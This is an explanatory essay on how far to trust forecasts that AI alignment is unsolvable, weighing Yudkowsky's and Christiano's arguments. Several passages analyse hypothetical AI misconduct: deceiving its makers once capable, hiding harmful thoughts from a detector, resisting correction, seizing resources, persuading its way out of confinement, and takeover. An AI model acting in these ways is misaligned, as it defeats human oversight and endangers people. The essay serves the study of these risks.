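# When no one can see how a problem could be solved: how far to trust the judgement that it is unsolvable

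## What it means to call a problem unsolvable, and where the dispute arose

Calling an open problem unsolvable is a forecast, often made by the people who have worked on the problem longest. Suppose a researcher has spent fifteen years on one question. She has tried a dozen approaches, watched colleagues try a dozen more, and can explain why each failed. She concludes that nobody will solve it. A colleague who has read the same papers accepts most of her explanations but expects somebody to find a way. When she asks him how, he cannot say, but he answers that people who solved hard problems in the past could not have described their solutions ten years earlier either.

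When two people disagree about whether a problem can be solved and neither has a proof, anyone who has to rely on them (a funder, a student choosing a subject, a government) must decide how much each judgement is worth. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence have had a dispute of this kind for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thinks that humanity will not learn in time how to make very capable AI systems safe. Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led OpenAI's work on AI safety, has long thought humanity's chances are better. To weigh the two views, we first need to know what Yudkowsky is claiming.

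### Four things "unsolvable" can mean

A problem is unsolvable in principle if no solution exists, regardless of time, talent or the number of attempts. The usual example is perpetual motion, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out. Showing that a problem is unsolvable in this sense requires a proof or a very well-tested law. No finite number of failures strictly refutes the claim that a solution exists, although a single success would prove it.

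People also call a problem unsolvable when they mean that it can't be solved with the methods at hand. Even a proof of impossibility applies only to the methods it covers. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that this is impossible with those tools, although a ruler with two marks on it makes it possible.

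With a deadline, the claim changes again and becomes that the problem cannot be solved in time. A treatment that needs ten more years of work will not save a patient who has two years to live. The relevant evidence is how fast the work is progressing, how many people are doing it and whether anyone can move the deadline, none of which shows whether a treatment is possible.

Last, a problem may be impossible to solve without failing first. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 90% for twenty-two. An engineer who can make twenty-two attempts will probably succeed, while one whose first failure is fatal has a 90% chance of ruin. Real engineers also learn from their failures, so their odds improve with each attempt and the gap between the two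 engineers' chances is wider than the formula gives. Yudkowsky calls the first attempt at which failure is irreversible, so that nobody can learn from it, the "first critical try".

A problem is unsolvable in practice if limits of method, time or attempts will keep people from finding and using a solution, even if one exists. A problem that is unsolvable in principle is also unsolvable in practice, but the reverse does not hold. Inferring one practical claim from another also takes an extra premise. To get from "no method we have works" to "nobody will solve this within ten years", the researcher has to assume that no new method will turn up in those ten years. Her fifteen years of failures are strong evidence about the old methods but much weaker evidence for that assumption, so her colleague can accept every failure she describes and still reject the assumption.

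Yudkowsky grants that people could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries, but denies that they will solve it in the time available and on the first critical try. His co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, adds a condition about methods. In September 2026, he wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like the current techniques is that everyone dies. Evidence that the deadline is further off, or that early failures will be survivable and instructive, would weaken both men's position, but evidence that a solution exists would not.

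### Alignment, and the people who argue about it

The problem in dispute is AI alignment, which means making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their makers intend. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. The difficulty starts with the way developers build these systems. They run a training process that adjusts a vast number of internal values until the system's outputs score well on some measure. Because they do not write the goals in, they then have to work out from the system's behaviour what it is pursuing. A system with the intended goal will score well, but so may one with a different goal if scoring well helps it keep its influence, and the developers cannot tell from the scores alone which one they have. The dispute is largely about systems that nobody has built yet. In *Alignment remains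 a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, a researcher there who posts as evhub judged most current systems to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

Much of the dispute has taken place among the rationalists, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. The journalist Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes the movement's professed aim as helping people to overcome their biases, think clearly and debate openly, and adds that Yudkowsky was an optimist before he became a pessimist. Rationalists like to state beliefs as probabilities, and people in and around the technology industry compare their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will doom the human species. These figures quickly show how far apart two people are, but they are not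 measurements. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that each is a subjective opinion, with no quantitative model or set of past cases behind it (text in Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Rationalists also put unusual trust in argument, and will follow an argument to conclusions far from what most experts believe. That can be a strength when the experts have not looked at the question, but it leaves an outsider with little to check when two rationalists disagree. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano (2022) complained of a view that was contested even inside this small community and whose support came "almost entirely from reasoning and argument". He wrote that if twenty years of thinking had given Yudkowsky good intuitions, Yudkowsky ought to be able to make better predictions than people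 who lacked them.

Psychologists distinguish between the inside view and the outside view in forecasting. A researcher taking the inside view starts from the details of the case. She knows why each plan failed, sees no plan without a similar fault, and expects that to continue. A researcher taking the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out, such as how many problems that had resisted this much effort for this long were solved in the next ten years. The inside view uses what is special about the problem but leaves out any solution the forecaster has not thought of. The outside view corrects for that, provided that somebody can say which cases are similar. This is difficult for alignment. One person will compare it to ordinary engineering problems, most of which are eventually solved, and another to problems where one mistake ends the project, and the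 choice of comparison largely determines the forecast.

### From the research years to open pessimism

In 2008, Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts on how to attempt problems that look impossible, when he still meant to solve this one. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, then spent years on the theory of how to make advanced AI behave as intended. Soares left Google to join it in 2014 (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). One of MIRI's targets was corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for corrigibility but did not find one. As late as 2018, its leaders felt fairly good about their own research.

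By the end of 2021 they no longer did, and said so in public. MIRI released a series of long written conversations in which Yudkowsky and Soares debated Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and others. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), some participants found that they forecast in different ways. Several had been asking one another for a "mainline", a single connected story of how things will go that answers many separate questions. Others objected that they had no such story, because they spread their probability over many possible futures, each unlikely on its own. One participant asked those who were hopeful to describe at least one good future in full detail, to check that its parts fit together. Failure to do so looks like a sign of unfounded hope to someone who thinks in mainlines, but is much weaker evidence to someone who thinks in distributions, though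 the consistency check is still a fair request.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes the post's opening: "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". This is a prediction about what people will do, but it is easy to misread as a claim about what can be done. Two months later Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists his reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Christiano replied the same month with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

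The two men held similar views of the methods available in 2022. Christiano accepted that powerful AI systems have a good chance of taking power from humanity irreversibly, and that no existing alignment plan was very likely to work without a lot of iteration and fixing. He also accepted that alignment isn't guaranteed to be solvable, because nobody chose it for being tractable, as scientists often choose their problems.

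In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from research to policy and persuading the public. The blog Astral Codex Ten described this as a bet that people had tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if somebody put the case plainly. Yudkowsky and Soares did so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which appeared on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. A campaign to halt AI development makes sense for someone who thinks that a solution exists but will take decades to find, because a halt would allow more time. It would make equal sense for someone who thought there was no solution, so the campaign alone does not show which its leaders believe.

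### Where the leading figures stand in late 2026

According to a September 2025 *New York Times* profile, whose opening Currier (2025) reprints, Yudkowsky told the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. This is Yudkowsky's best-known estimate. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) still called for "all hands on deck", which is consistent with Yudkowsky thinking the outcome very likely but not settled.

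In October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than half, though he said he does not think the outcome is inevitable. Gioino reports that Soares compared his confidence to that of someone watching a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is sure that Carlsen will win but less sure which piece will give mate. Like the optimist's claim in the opening example, this expresses confidence in a result without describing the steps. The strength of such a claim depends on the evidence behind it. Carlsen's long record against weaker players supports the chess prediction, but there is no comparable record for Soares's prediction because nobody has yet faced a superintelligence.

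Christiano has become much more alarmed. In an older interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at about 10%, counting only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and it turns out not to be trying to do that. In his lectures of November 2026, he said that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. The two figures don't show a fivefold rise in one estimate, because the later one covers takeover in general and assumes the fastest route.

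Christiano's expectations about speed have changed more visibly. He once gave advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In November 2026 he told the same host that there was perhaps one chance in three of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), quotes him naming the pace of progress as the most obvious thing he had got wrong. A good part of his new alarm is therefore about how soon superintelligence may arrive, and he can feel it without thinking that alignment itself is harder than he used to think.

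Christiano has not given up on a solution either. Patel summarizes him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and as hoping that AI systems will work out the answer themselves while AI research accelerates. This is the position of the colleague who expects a solution but cannot describe it, except that here AI systems would do the searching.

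### The points on which they part

Both sides now regard the danger as grave and the existing methods as inadequate, but they still disagree about how much people can learn before the first critical try. Christiano agrees that there will be such a try, but he thinks researchers can learn beforehand by studying failures in weaker systems and testing remedies on them. Yudkowsky expects many of the decisive problems to appear only once a system is dangerous.

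Yudkowsky takes his own years of unsuccessful work on the problem as strong evidence of how hard it is. Christiano sees a small group that made little progress on a question to which society has given very little effort, and concludes that nobody yet knows how hard it is. Yudkowsky also tends to expect that a flaw he finds in one plan will recur in the next, whereas Christiano asks whether future researchers, free to choose the details, could avoid it.

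They disagree about whether AI systems will speed up alignment research substantially before those systems can overpower people, or too late to matter. That question has become pressing now that Christiano's hope depends on it.

They also disagree about plans. Yudkowsky looks for a plan that could work and, finding none, expects failure. Christiano doubts that the worlds in which humanity survives have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for. The demand for a plan persists among rationalists. In December 2026 Zvi argued in *AI #197* that people who cannot say what they would do even with an aligned superintelligence should not be trying to build one. The optimists have done little to meet this demand. A contributor to *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, an online question session, observed that experimentally minded researchers tend to share intuitions about how far people can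 get by solving alignment problems as they arise, but thought nobody had written those intuitions up well.

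## The case for trusting the pessimist

Yudkowsky thinks that alignment has a solution. In "AGI Ruin" he writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks, the layered mathematical systems behind modern AI. For decades most of these networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that carries signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually switched to a simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and it worked much better. Yudkowsky expects that humanity will still be using alignment's equivalent of the sigmoid when it reaches the first critical try.

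He also sets a low standard for success. He would settle for a powerful AI that carries out one decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If anyone survives, he counts the problem as solved. His pessimism therefore does not come from demanding proofs of safety or perfect agreement with human values.

His colleagues' forecasts also depend on circumstances. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the obstacles he considers central, and he calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because the problem is extraordinarily hard on a purely technical level. Rob Bensinger, who worked with both men at MIRI, wrote in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that he would be outright optimistic if he learned that AGI was 200 years away.

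### A deadline, one critical try and no plan

Yudkowsky's argument in "AGI Ruin" starts from a deadline. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so a careful developer cannot solve the problem by holding back. He writes that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the leaders held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. He and Soares now campaign for a worldwide halt, which would remove the deadline his argument starts from.

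The next difficulty is the first critical try. Developers can safely train and test only systems too weak to kill them, so they have to rely on that training still working in much stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects many problems to be missing from the weak systems. For example, an AI will not deceive its makers about its aims until it is able to and has a reason to. If we know nothing else and guess that deception comes midway in the order in which problems appear, about half of the problems will appear only later. That fraction rests on a guess, but the reasoning does show that a clean record in weak systems is little evidence about problems that arise only in strong ones.

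Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. For this to work fully, they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce each one, and find remedies that still hold in the real case. If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, all three would succeed about 34% of the time. The percentages are only illustrative, but Yudkowsky is right that a failure at any one step would leave a gap.

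He thinks either limit alone would leave humanity facing a terrible challenge by historical standards, whether it had a deadline but unlimited safe retries or unlimited time but only one critical try.

His last premise is that nobody has a plan. In his picture of a world that survives, people have had a plan for decades by this point, written down and not secret. Key people look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. When somebody suggests a problem that might later kill everyone, colleagues answer with a way to solve it or a reason why it won't arise. Half of the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead. He expects many of these worlds to die anyway, so he regards a plan as necessary but not sufficient for survival. In our world, he writes, every candidate plan fails as soon as he points out the holes in it.

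Yudkowsky's response to one proposal shows how he uses these premises together. Developers might build a detector that reads an AI's internal workings and train the AI whenever the detector finds a harmful thought. Yudkowsky objects that this training partly removes harmful thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. The developers could avoid that by never training against the detector and refusing to run an AI that it flags, but then, he says, a less careful competitor destroys the world two years later. By his argument, a plan has to solve the technical problem and do so before a less careful competitor builds a dangerous AI.

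If survival requires a workable plan, and none will exist in time, humanity will not survive. That inference is valid, but the flaws in existing plans show only that there is no workable plan now. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to Yudkowsky's April 2022 announcement, summarizes him as also claiming that nobody is on course to find one.

Yudkowsky supports his pessimism with a judgement about the people searching for a solution. He writes that AI safety researchers mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, that the field cannot recognise real progress, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. According to the *Transcript* of a question session after his 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, he said that the companies could spend perhaps ten times as much on alignment and still not get to a tenth of what they need to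 do, because they do not know how to turn money into the knowledge they lack. A field could have these failings even if its problem had an easy solution. An outsider can also investigate them with less mathematics than assessing the problem itself would require, for example by checking whether the field drops popular approaches once somebody has shown that they fail.

The premise that survival requires a plan has weaker support. Nobody has observed the surviving worlds that Yudkowsky describes, so the premise has to rest on what people needed in comparable undertakings in this world. The claim that every plan has a hole rests largely on his own verdicts, but many items on his list name a type of plan and the point at which he thinks it fails, so a reader who can follow the technical argument can check them.

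### The pivotal weak act

Yudkowsky most openly infers from a failed search that there is nothing to find when he discusses what an aligned AI would have to do. He thinks that, because of the deadline, the first developers to build AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. To illustrate the power required, he uses the example of destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, which he says he does not advocate. Such an act takes a very capable AI, which would be dangerous if the developers had made any serious mistake.

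It would help a great deal if an AI could prevent later disaster while still too weak to be dangerous, by doing something that people could not already do without it. Yudkowsky writes that nobody in his community has named such a "pivotal weak act" because "nothing like that exists".

The weight of the failed search as evidence depends on how likely it was to find such an act if one existed. Yudkowsky says the failure is "not for want of people looking". But the people looking belonged to a small community, and some of its members, discussing "AGI Ruin" after it appeared, said they had avoided the subject of pivotal acts. They found it alarming, feared giving dangerous people ideas, or assumed somebody better qualified was working on it in private. If many people who might have found an answer were not looking, or were not sharing what they found, the lack of a known answer is only weak evidence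 that none exists.

Yudkowsky has another reason, which does not depend on anyone having searched for such an act. The act must require more ability than people have, or they could do it today. Those who want to keep building AI will resist, and they are about as capable as those who want to stop them, so the AI has to find something that people could not find for themselves. The act must also require less ability than makes an unaligned AI dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks no act meets both conditions, because preventing every other AGI project in the world takes a great deal of power, and any AI with that much power is too capable to be safe through weakness alone.

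This reason would be close to decisive if ability were a single quantity, but a system can exceed people in one respect while remaining harmless in others. A chess program, for example, plays far better than any person and can do nothing else. Yudkowsky replies that the methods that best solve the problems we want solved also solve problems we would rather leave unsolved, just as any way of driving red cars also works on blue ones. His case against pivotal weak acts therefore depends on the premise that any AI able to perform one would have broad abilities. That is plausible for inventing new technology and stopping rivals worldwide, but he does not prove it.

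The same man and his colleagues have also searched for a way to align a superintelligence and failed, yet he still expects the textbook from the future to contain a method. He has an independent reason to think that pivotal weak acts do not exist, but he claims no such reason against alignment methods as a whole. The independent reason is therefore the main support for his conclusion about pivotal weak acts, and the failed search for them adds some confirmation.

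### Why an oversight is likelier to hurt than to help

In the *Bankless* interview, Yudkowsky addressed the hope that he has missed something. Asked what a good outcome would look like, he said it would look like him being wrong. He added that he is certainly wrong about something, but that he would have to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. When people build a rocket for the first time, he said, it is no surprise if they are wrong about the design, but it would be if their mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

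Suppose that one rocket design in a hundred reaches orbit, and that an overlooked factor changes a rocket's behaviour so much that the engineers might as well have picked another design at random. A rocket that would otherwise have worked then fails 99 times in 100, while one that would otherwise have failed reaches orbit only once in 100. The smaller the share of designs that work, the more likely an oversight is to ruin a working design and the less likely it is to rescue a failing one.

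Bensinger reports the same asymmetry in software, where good surprises are much rarer than bad ones and projects tend to run late and seldom finish early. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody can put the chance of winning a lottery at 50% just because "either you win or you don't". Uncertainty does not make success and failure equally likely when most possible outcomes are failures. A reader commenting on the *Transcript* of the question session made the related point that an engineering problem is not solved just because it turns out to be stranger than anyone expected.

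All this depends on the target being narrow. In support of that premise, Bensinger argues that if we picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some very ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would probably kill everyone. This is because such plans succeed more often if they also gather resources and remove possible threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat. He then argues that current training methods produce systems more like randomly chosen plans than like human engineers. This step is the most open to objection, since developers choose their training data and methods for a purpose. Bensinger replies that they are choosing how the system behaves in training, and that it may pursue something else in other settings.

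Yudkowsky's low standard does not, in his view, make the problem easier. In the question session he agreed that an AI that cared about people even a tiny amount would have reason to spare them, but said that producing that much care is the same problem as producing complete care. He compared it to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system for the rest, because somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11.

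The rocket argument works well against people who rely on a design they believe is safe, but less well as a defence of a forecast. A factor that engineers overlook still affects the rocket, whereas a mistake in a list of obstacles changes only what someone believes about how hard the problem is. If Yudkowsky has listed an obstacle that is not real, the problem is easier than he thinks. The rocket argument gives no reason to think such mistakes are rare, so he needs separate grounds for trusting the list.

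### A shared reason for failure

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, reviewed a range of current research proposals and looked for what each would do about one difficulty, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks most of them fail for the same reason. If many plans fail for unrelated reasons, the next one may still work, but a shared reason gives more grounds to doubt it.

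Soares expects an AI's abilities at some point to start working far outside the situations it was trained in, but he does not expect its alignment to carry over as well. The concepts through which the AI understood its goals in training may not extend as people intended, so a system that behaved well in training may stop following their goals outside it. He thinks many plans are attempts to get around this difficulty without solving it. They may improve the AI's behaviour before this shift, but the shift is likely to break the properties they rely on. He also wanted to point out proposals that he thought had some promise.

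The evidence for the sharp left turn comes largely from human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave more copies of their genes, but in "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky points out that they never came to want this as such. Selection gave them general intelligence, and they used it to develop technology far beyond that of their ancestors, including contraception, which reduces the number of copies they leave. Yudkowsky calls this our one data point. It proves that a training process can produce a capable mind with different aims, but one case cannot show how often this happens, or how much it matters that human developers can look ahead and natural selection cannot.

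The pessimist's position is stronger, and easier to test, if the plans all fail for the same reason. He can then predict that the next plan will fail too unless it deals with the sharp left turn, rather than say only that the plans so far have failed. His argument requires that the turn is real and that he has read each plan correctly. Critics can check his reading now, but the turn is a prediction about systems more general than any that existed when he wrote.

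Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the task to building space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair; to running nuclear reactors, where events can move faster than operators can react; and to securing computers against attackers who search for the one case the designers forgot. Their claim applies to AI built with anything like current techniques. It is much bolder if those techniques include every plan that AI companies now intend to follow than if they include only the training methods in use today.

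The book gives several separate grounds for expecting disaster, including that no alignment plan works even on paper and that a plan that did would not be enough. Such an argument is hard to defeat because a critic who refutes one ground still faces the others. If three grounds were independent, each had a 50% chance of being right, and any one was enough to bring disaster, the chance of disaster would be at least 87.5%. But if all three depended on the same assumption, and so were right or wrong together, they would give no more than 50%. Bensinger grants that an unnoticed error could spoil many arguments at once, but replies that the central concern is simple enough to check directly: very capable AI would have a decisive advantage over people, nobody is on course to know how to aim it, and an AI with the wrong aims would tend to take control of resources.

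### What would make the judgement expert

An outsider who cannot assess these arguments has to ask whether the pessimists' judgement is itself good evidence. Soares, quoted by Bensinger, says that alignment looks fairly difficult to him mainly because that has been his experience of working on it. People can learn things from such experience that are hard to write down, just as a locksmith may know that a lock will be hard to open before she can explain why.

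Yudkowsky also argues that people who can see that experience would make them more pessimistic should become more pessimistic now. New fields, he writes, begin with bright young optimists who fail repeatedly and become cynical veterans. The founders of AI research, for example, expected significant progress from a selected group working for one summer in 1956. In alignment, he argues, the first serious failure could kill everyone before there are any veterans.

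By the rules of probability, a consistent person's confidence today must equal the average of the confidence she expects to have later, weighted by how likely each result is. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that experience will leave her 20% confident of success, and a 20% chance that it will leave her 90% confident, she should be 34% confident now. If she reports 70%, she contradicts herself. The history that Yudkowsky cites only partly supports his argument, though. The AI researchers of 1956 badly underestimated how long their goals would take, but by his own account AI systems could do what they had wanted about seventy years later. The pattern suggests that problems take longer than newcomers expect, which is a reason to expect failure only when the deadline is short.

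People become experts through long experience if they regularly find out when they are wrong. By 2022 Yudkowsky had spent twenty-one years on the problem. Some of that work gave clear results, as when MIRI's researchers looked for a formula for corrigibility and could see that their candidates failed. But nobody has tried a plan on a superintelligence and learned whether a flaw Yudkowsky had found in it was fatal. He is wary of talent from fields with "tight feedback loops", where results quickly show who is good, because it may not carry over to alignment. The lack of such feedback in alignment also makes it hard for outsiders to measure his own skill.

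The pessimists' judgement went against their own work, as MIRI's turn from research to policy showed. People seldom find it comfortable to conclude that the approach they spent years on will not succeed in time, which is some reason to think the pessimists are sincere. It has less bearing on whether they are right about everyone else's approaches. In the question session, Yudkowsky rejected this way of judging the matter. He said that people who try to learn about AI by analysing the psychology of those who warn about it are in a trap, and have to look at how the technology works. His objection applies to admirers who trust him for his sincerity as well as to critics who call him a doomsayer.

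People who cannot examine the technology themselves can still judge a pessimist by his predictions. Yudkowsky has said that he learns nothing from most work in the field that he could not have told the researchers before they wrote the paper. If he had recorded such objections beforehand, naming the step at which each project would fail, and the projects had then failed there, a funder with no knowledge of alignment would have good reason to trust his next objection. An explanation he gives after a failure deserves less weight, because a clever person can find a reason for almost any failure.

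## The case for discounting the pessimist

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's long experience with alignment is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he writes that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve. If so, MIRI would probably have failed at alignment even if alignment were no harder than those problems, so its failure does little to show that alignment is harder. For example, he does not count MIRI's failed search for a formula for corrigibility as much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

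He had made a similar point to AI Impacts in 2019. He said he had worked on a lot of problems and knew that the first attempts often fail and that a solution may still come after ten years of effort. MIRI's researchers kept telling him that his methods missed the essence of the problem, and he wanted to know whether they had learned what the essence was by watching many plausible solutions fail. By his account, they more or less said yes, but he could find hardly any real candidate solutions that had failed so far.

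Christiano is judging a rival, and he names no problem outside alignment that MIRI tried and failed to solve. His argument also weakens over time, because each year that capable people work on alignment without solving it adds to the total effort. MIRI's researchers have explanations for their failures, and if an explanation is correct and applies to other people's methods too, the size of the group that found it does not matter.

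Yudkowsky also relies on a view of how research fields develop, as when he says that bright young optimists turn into cynical veterans. Christiano replies that this view does not rest on the history of science or on research experience, and he recalls two of Yudkowsky's predictions. Yudkowsky expected physicists to be wrong about the Higgs boson, whose existence they later confirmed, and he expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two predictions chosen by an opponent are a small sample, but they do test his ability to judge how far a field will get, which his argument depends on.

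### Failed versions and untried ones

An existence claim says that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. Suppose someone claims that some code opens a four-dial padlock. One working code proves her right, but a failed code rules out only itself. To prove her wrong, a sceptic has to try all 10,000 codes or find a reason why none of them can work, such as a bolt welded shut. The claim that alignment has a workable solution has the same form, except that nobody can try every possible solution because nobody has a list of them.

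Christiano complains that Yudkowsky moves too easily from doubting that a problem can be solved easily to doubting that it can be solved at all. In Christiano's view, when a technique does not solve a problem at once, Yudkowsky tends to conclude that research on it won't help much. For example, Yudkowsky's objection to training an AI against a detector of harmful thoughts shows that one use of the detector may backfire. Christiano says that judging the whole line of research means allowing for future researchers to choose the details that make it work. At a minimum, he says, a critic should address the strongest existing version and ask whether the objection will still be hard to overcome once people know more. One commenter made much the same complaint in a private list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin", written before reading Christiano's.

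Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence looking for a trick to use against its makers would find one, even if no one can say now what it would be. Christiano wants him to make the same kind of allowance, though a smaller one, for human researchers. The comparison is fair with regard to ability, but the two searches also differ in what counts as success. The AI only needs a trick that works, while the researchers must also be able to recognise that their method is sound before they stake everything on it. The right method will not save them if it is one of a hundred proposals and they cannot tell which.

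Yudkowsky had written that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about particular things in the world, as opposed to its own sense data or rewards. Another commenter answered that some mechanism must exist, because human genes already do something like this, reliably leading people to care about dogs, relatives and food. A third participant accepted the example but observed that nobody had chosen in advance what people would care about, whereas AI developers need to choose. The example therefore shows that a mind can come to care about things outside itself, but not that a developer can decide which things.

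Christiano adds that he has several hopes, any one of which would be enough. He told AI Impacts that there may be no serious problem, and that if there is one, people may cope with it by trial and error, solve it on paper beforehand, or decline to build an AI that would destroy what they value. He put the odds of a real problem at about two to one and the chance of a solution on paper at a third or more, but warned that he was making the numbers up.

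If we treat those two estimates as independent, a real problem without a solution on paper remains in 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%, of cases. In the same interview, Christiano said he expected failed alignment to destroy 10% of the future's value. To get from 44% to 10%, more than three-quarters of what is still at stake would have to be saved by a combination of three things: trial and error, restraint, and the possibility, which he hoped for, that even an unaligned AI might not be so bad. He admitted that these are not independent, since an incompetent society is more likely to fail at several of them at once. Much of his optimism in 2019 thus rested on how people and institutions would behave, which neither man can determine through his technical work.

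### Blank regions of the map

In 2018, when MIRI's leaders still felt fairly good about their research, Rob Bensinger wrote his friends a list of reasons not to be extremely pessimistic. He published it in 2021, after some readers took Yudkowsky's view that the situation was dire to mean that it was hopeless.

Bensinger compares a person's knowledge to a map and tries to explain why a blank region can feel like a dead end. Someone who thinks hard and finds no solution gets the impression that there is none. People are also bad at noticing which parts of their map are blank, so they may not sense that there is anything left to learn. What they have yet to learn may answer a question they never thought to ask, or show them that they can drop an assumption. Once somebody has found the solution, it looks obvious, and people forget how blank the map was. Bensinger also thinks that people are too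 eager to sort problems into easy ones and impossible ones. When new evidence appears, they switch from one extreme to the other and overlook the large middle ground of hard problems that may or may not eventually be solved.

He offered ignorance only as a reason against confident pessimism, not as a reason for optimism. Even this limited argument holds only if we are also unsure what share of the possible approaches would fail, because someone who knows that nearly all lottery tickets lose can be confident of losing.

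Bensinger warned that his list was one-sided. It includes reasons specific to alignment, such as that a single project could solve the problem without the rest of the world's cooperation, and that few people had tried hard to find approaches unlike MIRI's. It also includes the judgement of Yudkowsky, Soares and a colleague, who then thought the problem was doable. By 2021 Bensinger was somewhat more pessimistic and said he would no longer cite their satisfaction with MIRI's research. Anyone who treated their hope as evidence in 2018 should treat their later loss of hope the same way, or explain why only their favourable judgements count.

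Expecting problems to be solvable may also be a result of success rather than its cause. A short post, *Learned Blankness and Expectations of Solubility*, observes that very smart people tend to expect problems to be solvable and so look for solutions that others never seek. It then grants that the others may be right about their own chances, and that the very smart may expect solutions because they so often find them. Its examples are household nuisances, such as a lamp switch out of reach of the bed, and a habit that works on these may not work on a problem that has defeated specialists.

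### Yudkowsky's own warning

Yudkowsky gave the same warning years before his critics did. In *On Doing the Impossible* (6 October 2008), he distinguishes "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms from "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that", and admits that all his own uses had been of the second kind. When someone does not understand a field, he writes, she can't think of a solution to a problem in it. The problem may look much less difficult after a year or two of study, but she will never do that study if she calls it impossible at the start.

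His evidence was his own career, in which he says he overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem he met in AI. In 1998 he thought that building AI would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years, but a year or two later he thought a small organisation could begin with open-source software. He calls the second strategy "entirely wrong", and the large companies that now lead AI look more like his first guess. A problem can come to seem easier without being easier, so his change of view is weaker evidence than he thought.

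A second post from 2008, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, describes games Yudkowsky played against people who had told him that an AI shut inside a computer would be safe because nothing it said could persuade them to let it out. He played the AI, with $10 at stake in the first game and $20 in the second, and persuaded both opponents to release him. Onlookers still could not imagine how he had done it. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Both sides had agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot check how he won, but the results show that people had wrongly judged something impossible because they could not imagine how it could happen. The two losses also show that someone can fail at a feat he knows from experience to be possible.

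In the same post he says that building a "Friendly AI", his name at the time for an aligned one, is impossible, meaning that he sees no way to do it. He intends to try anyway, but he also uses the impossibility to dismiss other people's proposals. He writes that describing the flaws in each would take too long, and that the general rule is that a plan needing only ordinary effort cannot work because the problem is impossible. This is close to the habit Christiano objected to fourteen years later.

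Yudkowsky's later pessimism does not contradict these posts on whether a solution exists. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised edition of his 2022 list, keeps his statement that none of the difficulties is impossible in principle. His 2008 advice was to keep working for years because the confusion may clear. Following it requires having those years and surviving failed attempts. A short deadline and a first critical try that has to succeed rule these out, so a person can accept the advice and still predict that humanity will fail.

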